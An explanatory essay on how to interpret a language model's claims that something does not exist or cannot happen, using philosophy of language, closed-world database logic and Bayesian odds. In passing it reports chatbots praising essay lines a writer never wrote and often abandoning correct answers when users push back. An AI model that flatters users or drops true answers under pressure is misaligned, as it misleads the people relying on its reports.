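# How to read a language model's claim that something does not exist or cannot happen

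## What can a model mean by "there is no such thing"?

A language model is a computer program that generates text. It computes how likely each possible next piece is given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. These assistants often make negative statements, such as "there is no such study", "the contract has no such clause", "that never happened" or "this can't be done". An *absence claim* is a statement that something does not exist, did not happen or is not in a given source. An *impossibility claim* is a statement that something cannot exist, happen or be done.

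A model can base a sentence like "there is no such thing" only on what it retained from training and the text in front of it, even though the sentence reads like a plain statement about the world. These two sources have different gaps.

### What a model has to go on

A model starts out as a huge set of numbers, its *weights*, with more or less arbitrary values. Developers have it predict each next piece of a text and adjust the weights to improve the predictions. The text they use is the *training data*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns of a very large body of text, and post-training, in which developers refine the model, often to make it invent less. According to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the facts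 a model can recite emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text. After training, the model keeps only its weights and has no copy of the training data to look things up in.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model. In the April 2026 edition, the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran to January 2026, but its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive, was August 2025. Knowledge can also thin out gradually, starting well before the official cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models, without search, on 200 multiple-choice questions about the financial facts of each month. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5 began to fall with facts from October 2025 and reached its low level with those from June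 2026, the month Anthropic gives as its cutoff. Knowledge of other subjects may thin out on a different schedule.

The *context window* is all the text a model can read while it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Everything in a request counts towards it, including the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the conversation so far, documents and images. Anthropic's largest context windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A token is a word or a piece of one.

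Finally, many assistants can call programs known as *tools*, of which web search matters most here. Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool* describes how it works. The model generates a search query, other software runs the search and places the results in the context window, and the model continues writing. This can repeat several times. Whether a search happens also depends on the model's output. By default, Claude searches for things that are recent or likely to change and answers directly when a question seems to concern established facts. Search adds text to the context window for the length of that conversation and does not change the model's weights.

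### One sentence, five readings

Suppose a user pastes in a drug's information leaflet and asks whether anyone has tested the drug on children. The model answers, "There are no studies of this drug in children."

Suppose such a trial does exist. In 2011, a hospital in Hungary gave the drug to forty children and published the results in a Hungarian journal with few readers. (The drug and the trial are invented for this example.) Whether the model's sentence is false depends on which of at least five meanings it has.

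**None in the pasted documents.** This is true if no passage of the leaflet mentions a study in children. The leaflet in the example leaves out the Hungarian trial, so the claim is true. This is the easiest of the five to check, because the user and the model should have the same text. But the model may not have the full leaflet. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the standing instructions for one of its chat models, includes a reminder that people sometimes forget to upload the file they are asking about. In a long conversation, the software may also replace earlier text, including the leaflet, with a summary that leaves out details. "It doesn't mention children" can then be true of the summary even if the leaflet does mention them.

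A model may also see only part of a document and answer as if it had seen the whole. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested this on real drug labels. They asked about phrases that did not occur in a label's warnings section, and in one version of the test they showed the model only one subsection. The right answer was then "unknown", because the phrase might have appeared elsewhere in the section. With a plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that answer in 41.2 percent of cases and Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, in 10.5 percent. A third model, Qwen3.5-9B, always gave the right answer, but when it saw the complete section and could safely have answered "no", it did so only about a quarter of the time.

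**None in the search results.** The claim is true if the search ran and none of the results reports a study in children. It is false if the model overlooked even one result that does, but the Hungarian paper doesn't refute it if the search engine never returned that paper. The results depend on the query, what the search engine has indexed, and settings the user may never see. According to Anthropic, a developer can restrict Claude's searches to approved websites or limit the number of searches, and in newer versions the model writes code that filters the results before they reach the context window. Any of these can keep a paper from reaching the model. A search that matches nothing returns the same empty list whether no such paper exists or the query misspelled the drug's name.

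The claim may mean **none the model can recall** without documents or search. It is then true if this question leads the model to recall no study of the drug in children, and false if the same question brings up the Hungarian trial. If only a different question brings up the trial, such as one that names the hospital, it is debatable whether the model "can recall" it. A medical librarian who produces the paper shows that the model's recall is incomplete but does not refute a claim about what it recalls. Such a gap would be unsurprising, because Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche", and a small trial in a regional journal is both rare and niche.

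**None in its training data.** This claim is true if no text in the training data reports a study of the drug in children, and a single such text refutes it. It is a stronger claim than the one about recall, because a model can fail to reproduce what was in its training data. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on this kind of failure for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from the rest of the data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to give false answers on at least 20 percent of birthdays. A trial result described in only one paper is similar, though slightly less arbitrary than a birthday.

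The model has little basis for this claim because it cannot inspect its training data, and usually nobody outside the company can either. Anthropic (2026) describes the data behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and other material, including text generated by other models. Models have given wrong answers about even simple facts about their own data. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that uses dated questions to locate cutoffs, compares the date each model gives with the date its developer gives. Claude 3 Opus gave its cutoff as 2021, but Anthropic gave it as August 2023, and the test found a break in the model's knowledge in that same month.

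**None in the world.** On this reading, the sentence is true only if nobody anywhere has studied the drug in children, even in unpublished work. The Hungarian trial refutes it. An unpublished trial in a company's files would also refute it, though no search or training on public text could reveal that trial. People may also disagree about what counts as a study, such as a report on two patients, a trial that enrolled sixteen-year-olds along with adults, or a trial that the sponsor stopped after a month. Anyone who says there are no studies has taken a position on such cases, knowingly or not.

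In the example, the leaflet doesn't mention the study, the search didn't find the paper, and the model recalls nothing. Suppose the journal was also missing from the training data. Every claim about the model's sources is then true, but the claim about the world is false because the study exists outside those sources. One claim about the sources can also be true while another is false. If the journal had been in the training data, the model might still have recalled nothing, and if the user had pasted in the Hungarian paper, the model would not have needed to recall it. Even if a trial never happened, the sources may mention it, since a document can describe a trial that was planned but never run, or one that someone made up.

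A parent or doctor who reads the answer as "the leaflet doesn't mention any" has reason to look further, while one who reads it as "nobody has ever tested it" seems to have reason to stop. The model's sentence is the same in both cases. Deciding which reading is justified is a separate problem, and it depends partly on how the question was worded and whether a document was present.

### Four wordings

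A model could avoid much of this trouble by choosing its words carefully. English has at least four ways to give a negative answer here, and people often treat them as if they differed only in politeness.

"There are no studies of this drug in children" is, on its face, a claim about the world. "I found no studies" implies that the speaker searched, so it is false, or at least misleading, if the model answered from its weights alone. "I know of no studies" reports what the speaker can recall, and its value as evidence depends on who the speaker is. It is good evidence when it comes from a paediatric pharmacologist who has worked on the drug for ten years. "I don't know whether there are any studies" leaves the question open. Someone who is sure there are no studies can truthfully say "I know of none", but not "I don't know whether there are any".

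Producing the Hungarian paper would prove "there are no studies" false, but the other three wordings may all have been true when the model wrote them. A fair critic could complain about those three only that the search was shallow or the recall poor. The weaker wordings are therefore safer, but they can also be less useful. If somebody has checked a complete register of trials, "I don't know whether there are any" fails to give the answer that the evidence supports. Whether a failure to find something justifies a plain "no" depends on how complete the source is.

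Developers try to steer the choice. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 tell the model that it often "can't know either way" about events after its cutoff and should say so, and that it should neither confirm nor deny claims about that period that it cannot verify without a search. These instructions don't show how often the model follows them, and test scoring can push it the other way. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain points but never lose them. Their examples are invented dates and titles, but the same arithmetic applies to a flat denial. If "there are no studies" has a 30 percent chance of matching the answer key, it earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Tuning a model for high scores on such tests therefore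 favors the strongest wording.

### "Cannot"

Impossibility claims vary in a similar way. A trial that enrolled only adults cannot, as a matter of logic, also be a trial in children, because the description contradicts itself. "This drug can't get into the brain" is a claim about nature, and chemistry or an experiment would have to settle it. "I can't open the trial register" is about the speaker's ability, and might be false tomorrow if a developer adds a tool. "They can't have tested it on children yet, the company only announced it last month" is an inference from what the speaker knows, and an older trial under another name would prove it wrong. Words like "can't" and "impossible" don't show on their own which kind is meant, so a model may write "that's impossible" because it lacks access to a register or because it has found a contradiction.

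### Two ways to be wrong

A *false denial* treats something present or possible as absent or impossible. The model in the example commits one if its sentence is about the world. The opposite error, *false acceptance*, treats something as real or present when it is not. The model would commit this error if the user asked for the results of "the 2014 Lisbon trial" of the drug in children, which never took place, and the model supplied a dose and a success rate. Models' tendency to fill such gaps is well documented. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which does exist, each model invented a different title.

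A model that denied the existence of every study would never describe an imaginary one, but it would deny real ones. Accepting every study a user mentioned would prevent those denials, but the model would then describe imaginary studies. *Abstention*, declining to answer, avoids both errors, but the user learns nothing. A low rate of invented studies is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable unless we also know how often it denies real ones.

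A claim can also be true without good grounds. If the Hungarian trial had never happened, the model's sentence would have been true even on the strongest reading, and a test that compares answers with facts would have marked it correct. But the model would still have based it on only a leaflet, a search and its own patchy recall. It would have been right by luck, and the same kind of evidence could lead it to give the next user a false answer about another drug.

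## Is the claim about the world or about the model's information?

When a language model outputs "there are no studies of this drug in children", the claim may be about the world or only about the information the model had. People rarely spell out what a "no" covers, and their listeners usually work it out without noticing. Philosophers and linguists have studied how this happens, both for words of quantity, such as "no" and "every", and for words such as "might", "must" and "cannot". Their work helps readers decide which kind of claim a model's sentence makes.

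### "There's no beer"

If someone looks in the fridge and says, "There's no beer," listeners take this to mean there is none in the fridge, not that there is none in the shop next door. "No" is a *quantifier*, a word for how many things of some kind there are. Speakers normally apply it to a limited set of things, its *domain*, which here is the contents of the fridge. Philosophers call this narrowing *quantifier domain restriction*.

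In *On Quantifier Domain Restriction*, Stanley and Szabó (2000) compare several explanations of how "there's no beer", said in a kitchen, can be about only the fridge. One is that the sentence is short for "there's no beer in the fridge" and the listener supplies the missing words. The pragmatic explanation, which the philosopher Kent Bach defends, is that the sentence literally means there is no beer anywhere, which is false, but the speaker uses it to communicate something narrower and true. Stanley and Szabó reject both. In their *Reply To Bach And Neale* (2000), they hold that a noun always comes with a "domain index", a slot that the context fills with a set of things. In the kitchen, "beer" then means beer in the fridge, and the sentence is literally true.

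Suppose a model is given only a drug's leaflet and outputs "there are no studies in children", and somebody later finds a study elsewhere. If the claim covered only studies mentioned in the leaflet, it was true on Stanley and Szabó's account. On Bach's account, it was strictly false but may have conveyed something true. Anyone who marks such answers right or wrong is choosing between these accounts, probably without meaning to.

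On either account, the speaker still communicates a claim about the world. If a bottle of beer is behind the milk, the claim that there is no beer in the fridge is false, however carefully the speaker looked. Domain restriction limits the claim to beer in the fridge, whether or not the speaker knows about it.

### "Can't", in view of what?

"Must" and "can" also need something filled in. A judge who tells a defendant "you must pay" has the law in mind, while a detective who concludes "it must have been the gardener" has the evidence in mind. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, argues that such words are always relative to something in this way. Let A be the set of statements in view of which someone is speaking. Then, on her preliminary definitions:

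- "It must be that p" is true if p follows from A.
- "It can be that p" is true if p is compatible with A.

"It cannot be that p" is true relative to a set of premises A if "not p" follows from A. A can include laws of nature, the rules of a game, or just what somebody happens to know. Philosophers call this last use *epistemic*. John MacFarlane's *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive* (2008) gives the example of a speaker who says "Joe can't be running" because Joe's running shoes are hanging on a hook. The speaker means that the evidence rules out Joe's running now, not that Joe is physically unable to run.

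Under these definitions, the less A contains, the more it leaves open. If A is a leaflet that doesn't mention children, "someone may have tested it on children" is true in view of the leaflet, and "nobody can have tested it on children" is false, because nothing in the leaflet excludes a trial. To justify "can't", the speaker needs a further premise, such as that the leaflet lists every trial, and whether that is a fair assumption depends on how much the leaflet covers. A model with little information on a subject therefore has grounds to say that many things may be so, but very rarely that something can't be.

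The definitions fail if A contradicts itself, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The second half of Kratzer's paper is about this problem. If a user pastes in two versions of a contract with different end dates, the definitions imply that, given both, everything must be the case and nothing can be. People handle such documents by working out which version to trust, so a realistic account of "must" has to allow for that.

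### Whose information?

If an epistemic "might" depends on information, an account of it has to specify whose. MacFarlane challenges the simplest answer, that it's the speaker's. In his example, you overhear Sally talking about Joe, who you know isn't in Boston because you saw him in Berkeley an hour ago. In one version, Sally says, "For all I know, Joe's in Boston." In the other, she says, "Joe might be in Boston." MacFarlane expects you to judge that she spoke falsely only in the second version. But if "might" just meant "for all I know", you should give the same verdict on both.

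He also thinks that Sally would take back "Joe might be in Boston" once she heard where Joe was, and that it would be odd for her to stand by it. But *The Unthinkable, Might It Be?* quotes von Fintel and Gillies (2008), who observe that speakers feel no pressure to retract a statement that begins with "as far as I know."

One response is to count more people's information. Keith DeRose proposed in 1991 that "it is possible that p" is true only if nobody in the relevant community knows that p is false and the community has no relevant way of finding out. Who belongs to the community and which ways of finding out are relevant depend on context. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* illustrates the second condition with two cases. The mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. A more careful reading would have ruled the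 bay out, so he seems to have said something false. But a student in an exam can truthfully say "the answer might be 'Gettier'" even though the textbook would rule it out, because students may not open the textbook during the exam.

A model with no search tool is in much the same position as the student, while one that can search is closer to the mate with the log on the table. If a model that can search outputs "the trial may still be recruiting" when a single query would show that the trial closed in March, DeRose's account gives a reason to call the sentence false.

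MacFarlane objects that once other people's information counts, there is no good way to limit whose. Suppose Jane comes out of a closet where she has been hiding and says she has just seen Joe down the hall. Sally would retract her claim for Jane too, although she had no idea Jane was there. To cover every such case, "Joe might be in Boston" would have to mean that nobody who ever considers the sentence knows otherwise. Sally couldn't reasonably claim that, yet her original remark was reasonable. MacFarlane concludes that the sentence's truth depends on the information of whoever is *assessing* it, so it is true as Sally assesses it when she speaks and false as you assess it. This view is called *relativism*, and Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson reached a similar one in *Epistemic Modals in Context* (2005).

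Von Fintel and Gillies keep to the older view that the context of the conversation fixes the information, but add that it often does so only loosely. They imagine Pascal and Mordecai playing Mastermind, in which one player guesses the other's hidden row of coloured pegs. After a few hints, Pascal says, "There might be two reds." Mordecai, who knows that there aren't, can properly answer "That's right, there might be", going by Pascal's information, or "That's wrong, there can't be", going by his own.

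The dispute is mostly about "might". A mistaken "can't" is harder to defend. If A contains only known facts, and ruling something out means entailing that it is false, then "there can't be such a trial" is false whenever the trial exists. This holds no matter whose knowledge counts, because nobody can know a falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes looser accounts. On one, A can include records, which may contain mistakes. On another, a possibility is ruled out once its probability falls below some threshold. On either account, "there can't be such a trial" could be true given the model's information even though the trial took place.

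The same article points out that A can contain information that nobody knows. For example, someone can talk about what might be the case "given the information on this drive" without anyone having read the whole drive. Similarly, a model's information could mean everything that training stored in its weights or only what a particular question brings out.

### Three accounts of a model's denial

Suppose a model outputs "There are no studies of this drug in children" without searching. The sentence contains no "might" or "can't", and it could be a plain claim about the world, a claim with an unstated "as far as I can tell", or no claim at all.

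Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, make the best case for the plain claim. They argue that if Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, whether or not Claude has beliefs or intentions. Many philosophers would disagree because, like Paul Grice, they tie meaning to a speaker's intention to communicate. Stone and Stojnić point to how people use the output. For example, the columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find holiday camps for his children, matched the names it gave to real camps and enrolled a child in one.

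Complaints about errors also make sense only if the output means something. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it praised lines she had never written. Those lines can be called fabricated only if the output was about her essays. Similarly, "there are no studies" can be called a false denial only if it meant that no studies existed.

The weakness of this account is that judging a sentence only as true or false ignores how little evidence the model may have for it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" with no access to a calendar. The paper argues that asserting something means presenting oneself as being in a position to know it, and this model is not in that position. The problem is easier to miss when the claim is negative, because a model without a calendar that outputs "you have no meetings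 this afternoon" will be right whenever the afternoon happens to be free.

One reason not to read a silent "as far as I can tell" into the claim is that it would change the subject from the studies to the speaker. Listeners often supply unspoken limits, but one like "in the fridge" only narrows which beers are in question. Adding "as far as I can tell" would, however, reflect the narrow grounds for the claim.

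It also makes sense to say "As far as I can tell there are no studies, but there may be some", but not "There are no studies, but there may be some". If every flat denial contained an unspoken "as far as I can tell", both sentences should sound fine. MacFarlane explains a similar oddity in "Joe might be in Boston, but he isn't" by saying that anyone who flatly states that Joe isn't there presents himself as knowing it.

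If a model's claim that no study exists implicitly included "as far as I can tell," it would also be almost impossible to refute, since a critic would have to show that the model could have recalled a study, which hardly any user can do. People who ask whether anyone has tested a drug on children want to know about the drug. Readers are often right to treat the answer as if it included that qualifier, but the qualifier isn't part of what the sentence means.

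MacFarlane's retraction test doesn't settle the matter, because a chatbot's apology is poor evidence of what its first answer meant. When a user produces a study, a chatbot will often apologise and withdraw its denial, just as Sally would. But Stone and Stojnić cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that chatbots also frequently give up correct answers when a user challenges them.

The third account is that the model isn't reporting anything. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. They were writing mainly about models that had only been pretrained. They argue that because it is "role-play all the way down", the chatbot has no literal beliefs and can't assert a falsehood in good faith or deliberately deceive. They imagine a model whose training ended before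 Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. If it names France as world champions, in their view it is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

In a game of twenty questions, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes/no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, if "there are no studies" becomes "a small trial in 2011" when the user regenerates the answer, the denial may not have reflected a settled view either.

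But role play can't fully explain denials, because they can depend on the facts. In Min and colleagues' test on drug labels, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" only when the whole section was in its context window. Calling that "no" a likely continuation doesn't explain why some answers are correct, because inventions are likely continuations too.

Shanahan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A chatbot playing a knowledgeable assistant answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, because that answer appears many times in the training data in contexts where accuracy matters. Playing the part well therefore often requires getting the facts right. This link between role and fact is less reliable for absences, because people rarely write that nobody has tested some obscure drug on children.

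Ruyant (2026) proposes that a chatbot's outputs are props in a game of make-believe, an idea closely related to role play. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) responds that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. A user who acts on the answer is treating it as a claim about the world rather than as part of the game.

### What the sentence says and what supports it

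Stone and Stojnić remark that questions about language and questions about systems are more separate than one might expect. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate them. "There are no studies of this drug in children" can be a claim about the world even if the model's only basis for it is that it recalls no such studies, and the model can produce it by imitating a knowledgeable assistant. These descriptions don't conflict, because they concern what the sentence means, what supports it and how the model produces it. Shanahan seems to allow for this. A footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) presents role play as a way to use human terms for models "with a degree of impunity", which makes it a vocabulary for describing the system rather than a theory of when its sentences are true.

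When a pharmacologist says flatly that there are no studies, she also implies that she has good grounds for saying so. With a model, it is unclear, and still disputed, whether anyone gives that assurance. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* calls a model's output derivative testimony, because the model has picked up the forms of human testimony from its training data but doesn't take responsibility for its output as a human witness would. A confident tone is an imperfect sign of good grounds even in people, and a reader would need separate evidence that it is any sign of them in models.

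### Do models connect assertion with belief?

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves could be true at once. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. "There are no studies, but I don't believe that" is absurd for the same reason.

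Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models recognise the absurdity and, if so, why. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models that anyone can download, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They ran each model with and without a reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and had an imaginary speaker named Robin sincerely add "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". Then they asked the models whether what Robin said made sense.

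Overall, the models accepted "but that's okay" most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentence didn't generally make the models more willing to accept it, so they hadn't just memorised a bad phrase, but changing the situation did. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so Robin is no longer vouching for the first half. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The same change added only 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentence.

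Most of the models could tell asserting from reading aloud. The researchers then asked whether they did this by thinking about the speaker. They gave each model twelve situations and had it rate how likely Robin was to say various things. In one, Robin has checked and has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. Nearly every model rated it plausible that she would state what she believed, despite her evidence. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models generally fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what your evidence supports". The results for the K2 models were less clear.

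In a separate step, the models received Robin's sentence and rated how likely she was to be in each situation. Their answers often conflicted with their earlier ones. Of the situations in which a model had indicated that Robin would *not* say Moore's sentence, the same model families, answering without reasoning, still counted 2 to 34 percent as situations she might be in when she said it. With reasoning, they counted 27 to 58 percent.

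When the prompt gave no background, the models cited either Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief in 70 percent of their written reasoning chains, and then rejected the sentence. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than working it out by reasoning about speakers. They warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and that larger proprietary models may behave differently.

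The models were judging Robin, so the study doesn't show whether a model believes its own denials, which would take experiments on introspection. But it gives reason to doubt that a model which knows the rules for flat assertion will follow them in its own answers. These models didn't reliably apply the rule even across questions about Robin. And if they applied "assert only what you believe" to themselves, which the study didn't test, a flat "there are no studies" could still express only a hunch.

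### Cues that settle the scope

The conversation often makes the scope of a claim clear. Stone and Stojnić note that chatbot replies read as answers to the user's question and that readers use the conversation to work out what words like "them" refer to. Readers can work out what "no" covers in the same way.

| Cue | Scope it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The question: "Does the leaflet mention…?" or "Has anyone tested…?" | The leaflet in one case, the world in the other | The model may answer a narrower question than the user asked |
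| An attached document | That document | The user may have attached it only as background |
| A search just before the answer | The search results | The model may rely on what it recalls and ignore the results |
| "In the text", "in these results" | The source it names | Part of the source may never have reached the model |
| "Known", "documented" | Whatever people have put on record | It leaves open who has to know, or whose records count |
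| "Ever", "anywhere" | The whole world, at any time | The word widens the claim without adding any evidence |

Cues can also conflict. If a user attaches the leaflet and asks, "Has anyone ever tested this on children?", the attachment suggests that the question is about the leaflet, but "ever" suggests that it is about the whole world. "No studies in children" would be a natural answer under either reading. "No known studies" doesn't specify whose information counts, though it sounds more careful. It could mean that regulators know of none, that paediatricians know of none or that the model recalled none.

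The user could ask whether the model meant the leaflet or the world, but the reply would also be generated text and might misdescribe what the first answer was based on. It is safer to ask two separate questions, one about what the leaflet mentions and one about what anybody has done.

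## When does not finding something justify the answer "no"?

If a drug leaflet doesn't mention any studies in children, that shows there are none only if the leaflet would have included them. A traveller who can't find a flight in the airline's timetable concludes that there is no such flight, and is usually right. Failing to find a restaurant in a guidebook is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because guidebooks leave most restaurants out. The two sources differ in *coverage*, which is how completely a source records the kind of thing someone is looking for.

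### Closed and open worlds

Database designers faced this problem early because a program needs a rule for questions its data don't answer. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; usually cited as 1978) describes two such rules. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything the database does not contain or imply is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, it is unknown. Reiter's example of a closed world is an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, he concludes that the flight doesn't connect those cities.

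He also gives a toy example with four teachers, three students and a table of who teaches whom. Two of the teachers teach student B, so the obvious answer to who does *not* teach B is the other two. But under the open-world assumption the program returns nobody, because the table doesn't record that those two don't teach B. To get the obvious answer, someone would have to add the eight negative facts to the four positive ones. In a real database, negative facts outnumber positive ones by far more, and the closed-world assumption removes the need to store them.

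Whoever adopts it assumes, in Reiter's words, that "there are no gaps in our knowledge". If the school doesn't know whether a certain teacher has a certain student, the missing entry still counts as a "no". Reiter thought the assumption was warranted in most applications. That is plausible for timetables and payrolls, where somebody has the job of keeping the list complete, but few of the texts that people paste into a chatbot are maintained that way.

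The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a record states that a trial took place in either Budapest or Szeged. The record doesn't establish which city it was, so the assumption makes it false that the trial was in Budapest and false that it was in Szeged, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database whose statements never leave open which of several things is true, but ordinary prose often leaves this open.

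Many sources are complete about some things and patchy about others. Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues study databases like this in *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*. Under the *local closed-world assumption*, a missing fact counts as false if the source is complete for that kind of fact, and as unknown otherwise. For example, a hospital's pharmacy record for a patient may list every drug the hospital dispensed but hardly any that the patient bought elsewhere. If the record has no entry for ibuprofen, the hospital didn't dispense any to the patient, but the patient may have taken some from another source.

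A model's recall is uneven in the same way. When a model outputs "no US state has a name beginning with B", it can draw on a list of fifty names that appears very often in its training data, so its failure to recall such a state is evidence that none exists. Failure to recall a trial of a little-used drug is much weaker evidence that there was no trial. It would be a mistake to treat everything the model doesn't recall as false, or to treat all of it as unknown.

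(Some writers on AI use the same terms for something else. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, calls a world closed when the cases a model meets resemble its training data.)

### "I would have heard of it"

The computer scientist Robert C. Moore gave the best-known everyday example in the 1980s, while developing *autoepistemic logic*, a formal logic for reasoning about one's own beliefs. He considered why he believed that he had no older brother. His reason was that he knew of none and believed he would know if he had one. Nobody had ever told him that he had no older brother, and he hadn't worked it out from other evidence.

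Someone who remembers no brother can usually conclude that they have none, because they would probably know about a brother. This is a local closed-world assumption, which treats one's own memory as complete on a particular subject. It would not work for third cousins, because most people have some they have never heard of, and it can fail even for brothers, since parents sometimes keep secrets.

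Often the news would have to come from other people. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg states the resulting inference in the title of a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. He had set out five conditions for it in a 2010 book, and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on them. All five apply to the invented Hungarian trial.

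| Goldberg's condition | What it requires | How it could fail for a model with no search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Somebody is in a position to find out and report | Nobody outside the hospital follows its trials |
| Reliable coverage | That source would report the thing if it were true | The training data leave out the journal |
| Sufficient interval | Enough time has passed for a report to arrive | The paper came out after the model's knowledge cutoff |
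| Silence | No report has arrived | A document in the conversation mentions the trial |
| Receptivity | The person would notice a report | The paper is in the training data, but this question doesn't lead the model to recall it |

Pedersen and Kallestrup cite the philosopher Axel Gelfert, who argues that relevant evidence has to spread beyond whoever first collects it. For example, a national news agency depends on a global one, which depends on its reporters. Similarly, the Hungarian trial has to get from the hospital to the journal, then into the training data, and then into the weights in a form that the user's question can bring out. If any of these steps fails, the trial will be missing from the model's answer, just as it would be if it had never taken place.

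Pedersen and Kallestrup's principle of good coverage is that, for a high proportion of the claims in some field, a person has evidence for the claim from a source if and only if the claim is true. The principle can fail because a source misses something true or because it reports something false, as *Der Spiegel* did in December 2012 when it put an obituary of the elder George Bush online while he was still alive. They show that where the principle holds, lacking good evidence for a claim is good evidence against it. They are inclined to think that Donald Rumsfeld was wrong to reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" when critics of the Iraq war pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction.

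Someone who treats silence as evidence also needs a reason to think their sources would have mentioned the thing if it were true. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, argues that people can gain knowledge this way if they know independently that they would have known if it were true. Moore had such a reason because he knew how families work. A user who reads "there are no studies" rarely has one, since the denial doesn't show that the model would have recalled the Hungarian trial.

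### What a denial does to the odds

Pedersen and Kallestrup's "high proportion" suggests putting numbers on all this. Suppose a user asks a model whether some thing X exists, and the model always answers either "yes" or "no". Two rates describe how it does on questions of this kind:

- *m* is the rate at which it denies things that exist (false denial).
- *a* is the rate at which it accepts things that do not exist (false acceptance).

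Let P(X) be the probability that X exists before the model answers. The probability that X exists and the model denies it is P(X) × m. If X doesn't exist, the model denies it whenever it doesn't wrongly accept it, so the probability that X doesn't exist and the model denies it is P(not X) × (1 − a). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that X exists, once the model has denied it:

odds after a denial = prior odds × m / (1 − a)

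This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. If the model sometimes abstains, 1 − a is no longer the rate at which it denies that imaginary things exist, so the formula must use that rate instead of 1 − a.

The most favourable value of a is zero, meaning that the model never falls for anything imaginary. Even then, the chance that X exists despite the denial can be large:

| Chance that X exists before the answer | After a denial, if m = 5% | After a denial, if m = 40% |
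|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 5% | about 29% |
| 90% | about 31% | about 78% |

The bottom right figure is easier to believe as a count of 100 questions, 90 about real things and 10 about imaginary ones. A model that denies the existence of 40 percent of the real things denies 36 of them. It also correctly denies all 10 imaginary things, so it never invents anything. Yet 36 of its 46 denials, or 78 percent, are wrong.

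A denial is weaker evidence if the model sometimes says that imaginary things exist. Suppose the model denies 40 percent of real things, and X was as likely to exist as not before we asked. If the model never affirms imaginary things, the chance that X exists after a denial is 29 percent. If it affirms 30 percent of them, the chance rises to 36 percent. If it affirms 60 percent, it denies real and imaginary things equally often, so its denials carry no information.

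Reiter's closed-world assumption corresponds to m = 0, meaning that the source never misses anything. If X is missing from such a source, the odds of X fall to zero, unless X was certain to begin with. An up-to-date timetable comes close to being such a source. When coverage is incomplete, the open-world assumption treats the answer as unknown. This is logically correct, but it leaves out how much not finding X may have lowered the odds.

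The prior that something exists is often high when the user names it, because people mostly ask about real things. Someone who asks about a paper has usually seen it in a bibliography, and a patient who asks about a drug may be holding the box. But a reference that came from another chatbot may well be imaginary, and so may a name from a rumour. A question such as "has anyone tested this drug on children?" names no particular trial, so the prior depends on the drug. The prior is close to 1 for a common antibiotic and low for a compound that a company announced last month.

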